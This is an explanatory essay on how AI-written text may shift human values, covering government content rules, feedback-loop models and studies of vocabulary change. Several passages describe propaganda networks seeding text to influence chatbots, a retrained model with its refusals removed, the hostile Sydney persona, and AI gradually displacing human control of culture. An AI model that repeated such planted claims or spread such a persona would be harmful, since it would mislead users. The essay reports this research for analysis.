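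In December 2025, Chinese regulators published draft rules that would extend the country's content requirements to chatbots with humanlike personalities. The chatbots' training data would have to conform to core socialist values and reflect traditional Chinese culture. These products are closer to fiction than to reference works, so the draft would cover an area that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly leave alone.

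The government's control is limited because many Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and retrain them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Refusals are also a weak way to teach values, because a pupil who gets no answer about 1989 learns less about it but does not become more patriotic as a result. Even three years of lessons with China's politics textbooks changed students' trust in officials much more than their sense of national identity. Pan and Xu did not examine stories or lessons, where a positive message about patriotism or harmony would be easier to include.

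### America's rule for government buyers

The American government has tried to influence language models through its purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

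The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" it forbids. Critics see this as the government choosing one side's list of biases and calling the result neutral. Supporters can point to real failures, such as the images of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniform that Google's Gemini generated in 2024 when users asked for pictures from 1943. Such images misrepresent history, but singling out one ideology gives suppliers little reason to look for slants in the other direction.

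In practice, the rule works mainly through disclosure. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and summaries of a model's training and limits. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. That month the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause that would bar suppliers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments.

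It is hard to tell whether any of this has changed what ordinary users read. The order applies only to government purchases. But a company that trains one main model for everybody may find it cheaper to change that model than to maintain a separate one for the government, just as American textbook publishers sell much the same book in Texas and California. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their tests of political bias within four months of the order. The order may have prompted them to do so, but OpenAI had already committed to objectivity, and both companies have conservative customers they want to keep.

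The two governments also differ in how they can penalize a supplier. A Chinese service that breaks the rules can lose its right to operate, whereas an American supplier can lose a government contract but may still sell a model with any political slant to other customers.

### Propaganda written for machines

People with no access to a model's training or instructions can still try to influence it by publishing text that may end up in its training data or search results. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Because hardly anyone visits the sites, researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the articles may be aimed at search engines and AI models. They called the tactic "LLM grooming".

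NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested this in early 2025 with 15 false claims from the network, such as one that the United States runs secret bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine. It put each claim to ten chatbots as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33% of their responses and debunked it in 48%. Most of the rest were non-answers.

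Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reached a much less alarming conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They questioned four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. 8% of the answers cited a Pravda site, many of them to rebut it. The citations clustered around narrow questions on which reputable outlets had published little, a gap that Alyukov and colleagues call a data void. A chatbot that searches the web and finds only one page about an obscure claim is likely to use that page, whether or not anyone planted it.

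The difference between 33% and 5% comes partly from the questions. All of NewsGuard's prompts concerned claims that the network had pushed, and a third imitated people who wanted propaganda. The test is therefore useful for finding a chatbot's worst failures, but a poor estimate of what ordinary users see. Alyukov and colleagues used only a small set of questions, so their 5% is not a reliable estimate of that either.

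The two explanations are also less opposed than they sound, because an organised campaign can create a data void by inventing a claim that nobody else will have written about for the first few days. In that case, the remedy is for reliable outlets to publish on neglected subjects and for chatbots to flag when their only source is unreliable. The tactic is still much better suited to spreading false facts than to changing values. A few pages can fill a void about an invented laboratory, but a few million articles on whether people should respect tradition would compete with everything already written on the subject.

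### Users and buyers

These efforts could matter less if readers get the values they ask for. A parent can request a bedtime story about an adventurous daughter, and a teacher can ask for a civics lesson with a mock trial. ChatGPT will write an argument for either side of most political questions on request. The heaviest users of made-to-order fiction specify plots in detail. On this view, a model's output mostly reflects its users' own values, and AI should make a culture more varied because every minority can have stories that no publisher would print.

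According to Stanford GSB, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt led many of the models to take a more neutral stance, and more users trusted the result. But the researchers supplied that change. Few people would think to ask for more female bears, for example, because readers have no reason to ask for the removal of a slant they haven't noticed.

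A simple average shows why defaults matter so much. Let $s_0$ be a model's default slant, $q$ the share of texts for which somebody asks for a different one, and $\bar{s}_r$ the average slant of those requests. The average slant of everything the model writes is then

$$\bar{s} = (1-q)\,s_0 + q\,\bar{s}_r$$

Suppose one text in ten comes from such a request, and people ask for liberal and conservative slants equally often, so that $\bar{s}_r$ is zero. The average then keeps nine-tenths of the default slant. The requests make the texts more varied but barely change the average, because the requested slants cancel out.

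Nobody has published a good estimate of $q$. The closest evidence suggests it is low for informational text. The British writers in Röttger and colleagues' study usually left the AI's version of their political opinion unchanged. People who read an AI summary at the top of a search page have not asked for a summary or a point of view. $q$ is surely higher for fiction, at least among the small group of users who make most of the requests.

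Personalisation could make AI fiction more tailored to users' values without anyone typing a request. A chatbot that remembers a user's religion, job and children can fit its stories to them. OpenAI's rules allow a chatbot to adapt its tone and details to the user, but not its position on a disputed question. That distinction is hard to apply to a story. If a chatbot has the heroine pray before her journey because the user's family is devout, the detail it adapts is also a choice about which values the story presents.

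Buyers also select which novels have influence. This gives some protection against values they dislike, but they can choose only from the books on offer. If most authors accept the model's first plot, a reader who wants a heroine to leave the village for good may find mostly books in which she comes back. Readers may not mind, since Wu and Piper's participants preferred GPT-4o's smoother morals.

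The argument that readers get their own values back is therefore strongest for people who write long prompts for themselves, and weakest for pupils, people searching for information and anyone who reads what somebody else generated. OpenAI and Anthropic could test it by publishing how often users ask for a particular viewpoint, and how often they request a story without specifying the characters' goals or the ending.

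## Models and traces of a feedback loop between AI text and human culture

Companies now train language models on web text partly written by AI and on ratings from people who may have used chatbots for years. If AI text has changed those raters' views, the new model learns the changed views and passes them on to its readers. A slant too small to matter in one reading could grow over many such rounds, or it could fade because each round passes on only part of it.

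### One trip around the loop

Suppose that a model's stories favour staying near one's family over leaving home. For the loop to strengthen that value in a society, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Readers come to care more about staying near family, and the change lasts.
2. The change shows in what they write or in how they rate a model's answers. Someone who only posts about football passes nothing on.
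3. Developers train on that writing or those ratings, and do not outweigh them with older text, chosen examples or written principles.
4. The new model's stories favour staying near family more than they otherwise would have.
5. Readers keep reading, instead of noticing the pattern and turning against it.

The second step is not automatic, because people may behave differently when they know they are teaching a machine. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment at Washington University with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People who thought their choices would help train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, at their own expense, because they wanted to teach it what is fair. Raters who behave this way would pass on the values they want a machine to have, which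 may differ from the ones they usually act on.

Even if every step works, the loop may add very little. Suppose that moving AI text by one unit moves people by $x$ units, and that moving people by one unit moves the next AI by $y$ units. An initial slant $s$ then grows to

$$s\left(1 + xy + (xy)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{s}{1 - xy}$$

If $x$ is 0.1 and $y$ is 0.5, only a twentieth of the slant comes back after each round, and the loop increases the original slant by about 5%. The loop greatly increases the slant only when $xy$ is close to 1, which means that people adopt nearly all of the AI's slant and the AI adopts nearly all of theirs.

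### An illustration with invented numbers

How much people adopt depends on what else influences them. Let $h$ be average public opinion on some question and $a$ the position of AI text, on a scale where 0 is the view people would hold without AI and 1 is the view the developer is aiming for. In each period, public opinion moves 1% of the way toward the AI text. It also moves 5% of the way back toward 0, because of family, work, older books and everything else that does not depend on AI. The AI text moves 50% of the way toward public opinion, as the developer trains on new human writing, and 10% of the way toward the developer's target:

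$$h_{t+1} = h_t + 0.01\,(a_t - h_t) + 0.05\,(0 - h_t)$$

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + 0.5\,(h_t - a_t) + 0.1\,(1 - a_t)$$

Public opinion settles near 0.03 and AI text near 0.19, wherever they start. The table shows what happens if the pull back toward 0, the human anchor, is weaker and everything else stays the same.

| Pull of the human anchor per period | Public opinion settles at | AI text settles at |
|---|---|---|
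| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the anchor, both end at the developer's target, even though the AI's pull on people is as weak as before. In the earlier formula, removing the anchor raises $x$ from one-sixth to 1. But starting from 0, public opinion would need more than 400 periods to move halfway to the target, or about 35 years if each period is a month.

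Training on people's writing protects people in this example because it keeps the AI's views close to theirs. If the AI didn't learn from people's writing and stayed at 1, public opinion would settle at 0.17 instead of 0.03, even with the full anchor.

Nobody has measured these rates for a value. The effects in Velez and colleagues' social media test faded quickly, which suggests a strong pull back toward earlier views on a single issue. But the anchor may not stay at 0, because children who grow up with AI-written stories have no earlier view to return to, and the views of their parents and teachers may have shifted as well.

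### How trust could lock in a belief

A loop can be much stronger when people do not realise that the AI is repeating their own views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies the risk of lock-in, where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and lasting while the alternatives disappear. In its mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's current beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own opinion twice. They grow more confident and report their confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone else.

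Suppose there are $N-1$ people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. The group is certain to miss the truth whenever

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

Otherwise the new measurements win and everyone reaches the right answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

How easy that threshold is to meet depends on how the weight the AI gives each user changes as the number of users grows. If an AI with a million users gave each of them a millionth of the total weight, lock-in would require people to trust the AI's belief more than their own. The model also concerns a question with a right answer that everyone keeps measuring, so the threshold has no direct equivalent for values.

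Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, each playing a person with an opinion from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy played a trusted expert who only summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told them how much to trust the expert, and real people may be harder to sway. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), which also simulates people's beliefs with language models, warns against treating its results as evidence about human behaviour.

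Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence in WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT models on a chatbot site. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages and checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer version of GPT. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When they followed heavy users individually, the change after a switch was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

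Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and do not know what caused the drops. A new version of the chatbot may be better at certain tasks, which would change what people use it for. The subjects that people raise with a chatbot are also weak evidence of what they value.

AI can also come between people who are influencing one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* tested nine language models that drafted or improved posts on 13 contested topics. The models shifted the opinions in the posts, for example toward gun control and against atheism, even with instructions to preserve the meaning. To see how this might spread, the study models a network in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion (weight $\lambda$) and the AI-edited posts they read (weight $1-\lambda$). Each edit moves a post a share $1-m$ of the way toward the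 AI's own position. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift in average opinion is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

times the average bias from editing everyone's starting opinion once. Suppose the AI moves posts 10% of the way. If people give their starting opinion half the weight, the final shift is about 0.9 times that bias, and if they give it a tenth of the weight, the shift is 4.7 times as large. In simulations on a real Twitter network, it reached 8.9 times. Stubbornness does the same work here as the human anchor in the invented example. This model covers only half of the loop, though, because the AI never learns from the posts it has changed.

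### Losing variety

A loop could also remove values from circulation without favouring any particular one. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies what happens when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. If a word makes up a share $p$ of the text, the chance that it is missing from a new batch of $M$ words is $(1-p)^M$. If the new text replaces all the old text, a missing word is lost permanently. Rare words are at no disadvantage on average, but they are the most likely to disappear by chance, like a rare gene in a small population.

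A word that appears once in 100,000 words has about a 30% chance of not appearing in a batch of 120,000 words. In a training set of hundreds of billions of words, that chance is practically zero, so bad luck alone will not remove a minority's values from a commercial model. What people and ranking systems choose to publish probably matters more. Riis shows that text keeps its richer structure if they select for quality, correctness or novelty, and loses it if they publish whatever the models tend to produce. The proofs apply to very simple models that predict each word from the few before it. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss of variety when people rely more on AI, in a simulation with only three variables (human cognition, data quality and model capability).

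Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* that people might accept such a loss because it benefits each of them at first. In their model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, but results vary, and the few who do better than the person they copied move the culture forward. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the average error and the variation, and that it does so more for "substitute" users, who let AI do most of the work, than for "complement" users, who only ask it for suggestions.

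In one comparison, complement use cut the average error by 20% and the variation by 5%, while substitute use cut both by half. The substitute population was ahead at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations. However, people in the model copy whoever is currently doing better, so substitute use took over when everyone mixed freely. Complement use could win only if people learned mostly within their own group, which gave the groups that kept more variation time to overtake the others. In one set of runs, more than 90% of learning had to take place within the group.

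The model is about skills, which can be ranked in a way that values cannot, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks strong empirical validation. The conflict between individual convenience and shared variety may still apply to values. A parent who accepts a chatbot's first bedtime story saves time, and the lack of variety becomes a problem only when many other parents do the same.

### Culture that no longer depends on people

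Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument. Like Brinkmann and colleagues, they view culture as evolving, and they argue that it has done less harm than it could have because ideas have always needed people to carry them. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it eventually runs out of followers.

If AI systems create, pass on and select more of culture, harmful ideas could spread without helping any human community survive. Selection might then favour ideas that AI systems reproduce easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies could then reproduce the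 character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to produce and refine new ideas faster than societies can learn to resist the bad ones.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back, which changed the course of earlier technologies. The Sydney case also supports the objection, since companies now usually adjust their chatbots to keep the character from appearing.

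Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult because companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This part of the argument depends more on the economy than on how AI-written stories affect readers. The argument also includes no rate or threshold, so present-day data can hardly confirm or refute it. The weaker sales of AI-written novels on Amazon suggest that human readers still have a lot of influence over which AI-written works succeed.

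### A loop in the laboratory

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built most of a feedback loop with real people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more happy or more sad on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on these judgements, and it labelled 65% of new sets "more sad".

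Fifty new participants did the same task, but saw the AI's answer after giving their own. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they encountered the AI, and 61% of the time by the last of six blocks. The 61% counts only answers they gave before seeing the AI's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying.

The classifier amplified the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent, with only 63% correct. When labels are close to random, a classifier makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the more common label nearly every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". It then classified every set as more sad. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, it did not amplify the bias. Liu and colleagues' training experiments with survey answers suggest that disagreement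 among raters could have a similar effect on values.

Other groups of participants saw answers from people, or were misled about where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | No clear rise (51.5% over all blocks) |

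The bias therefore spread partly because the AI's answers were more biased than people's and partly because participants gave more weight to answers they thought came from an AI. In a related task with moving dots, an accurate AI made people's own judgements more accurate, so learning from an AI can also correct errors.

Glickman and Sharot did not train another AI on the more biased judgements, so the experiment does not show whether a second round would have increased the bias further. They also did not test how long the bias lasted.

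Another of their experiments came closer to social attitudes. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager before and after seeing some of these pictures. White men's share of the choices rose from 32% to 38%, but hardly changed in a group that saw abstract patterns instead.

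These tasks are very different from questions about values. Judging the faces has a right answer, people have little reason to defend an impression formed in half a second, and it makes sense to learn from an AI that seems more accurate. In the terms of the invented example, the participants had only a weak anchor. The question about financial managers measures whom people expect to hold that job. Someone may expect a financial manager to be a white man and still believe that everyone should have an equal chance of becoming one.

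### ChatGPT's favourite words in human speech

Outside the laboratory, the clearest trace of AI text in human culture is vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether people had started to use words typical of ChatGPT when speaking, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. To identify those words, they had GPT models polish thousands of human texts and noted which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top. They then searched for the words in podcasts, and an updated version of the study covers episodes up to April 2026. Because a scripted podcast might contain text written by ChatGPT, they used software to select 824,634 episodes of mostly unscripted conversation.

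The researchers also estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The table shows how far "delve" was above or below its control, based on the share of episodes that contained it.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
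|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The 44% figure has a plausible range of 22% to 63%, and the rise in education podcasts could be due to chance. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, as the public came to see it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Other words, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common than their controls. In science and technology podcasts, 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most became more common after its release, though the rise was statistically clear for only 13 of them.

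The rise has several rival explanations. ChatGPT might have favoured words that were already becoming fashionable, but Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false release dates well before the real one. Some scripted episodes must have remained, since the software that detected unscripted speech was only about 90% accurate. Many speakers may also have picked up the words from other people or from articles without using a chatbot themselves, which would be a less direct influence of AI.

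The researchers tested the direct route by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. So people can pick up words from a chatbot without realising it, but the test came only minutes after the game.

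A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a less consistent pattern in 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common, including "crucial", which fell by 25%. Overall, the AI-associated words rose moderately, while their synonyms did not change significantly. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but it was still rare and the rise could be due to chance. Because the study compares only two periods, it cannot show whether the changes began with ChatGPT.

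### Why borrowed words do not show borrowed values

An influence strong enough to change people's vocabulary may be far too weak to change their values. A speaker loses nothing by switching between "delve" and "explore", which mean nearly the same thing. But someone who starts to put independence above family duty may make different decisions about work, marriage or caring for parents, and relatives will probably object. People also choose most words automatically, whereas a conflict between two values often makes them stop and think.

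Some word choices signal a political view, such as calling the same immigrants "undocumented" or "illegal." Researchers could choose pairs of words that opposing political camps use for the same thing, check which word AI systems prefer, and test whether people start using it more. They would also have to ask those people about the issue itself, because people can adopt a new term out of politeness or habit without changing their minds.

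The speech studies are better evidence about how AI's habits could return to AI. Podcast transcripts can become training data, and Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent anchor for new models. Use of "delve" also fell, and speakers seem to have avoided the word once they associated it with AI. Jedlička finds this kind of resistance missing from *Gradual Disempowerment*. Readers would find it harder to resist a preference for plots in which the heroine comes home, because they cannot recognise it from a single word.
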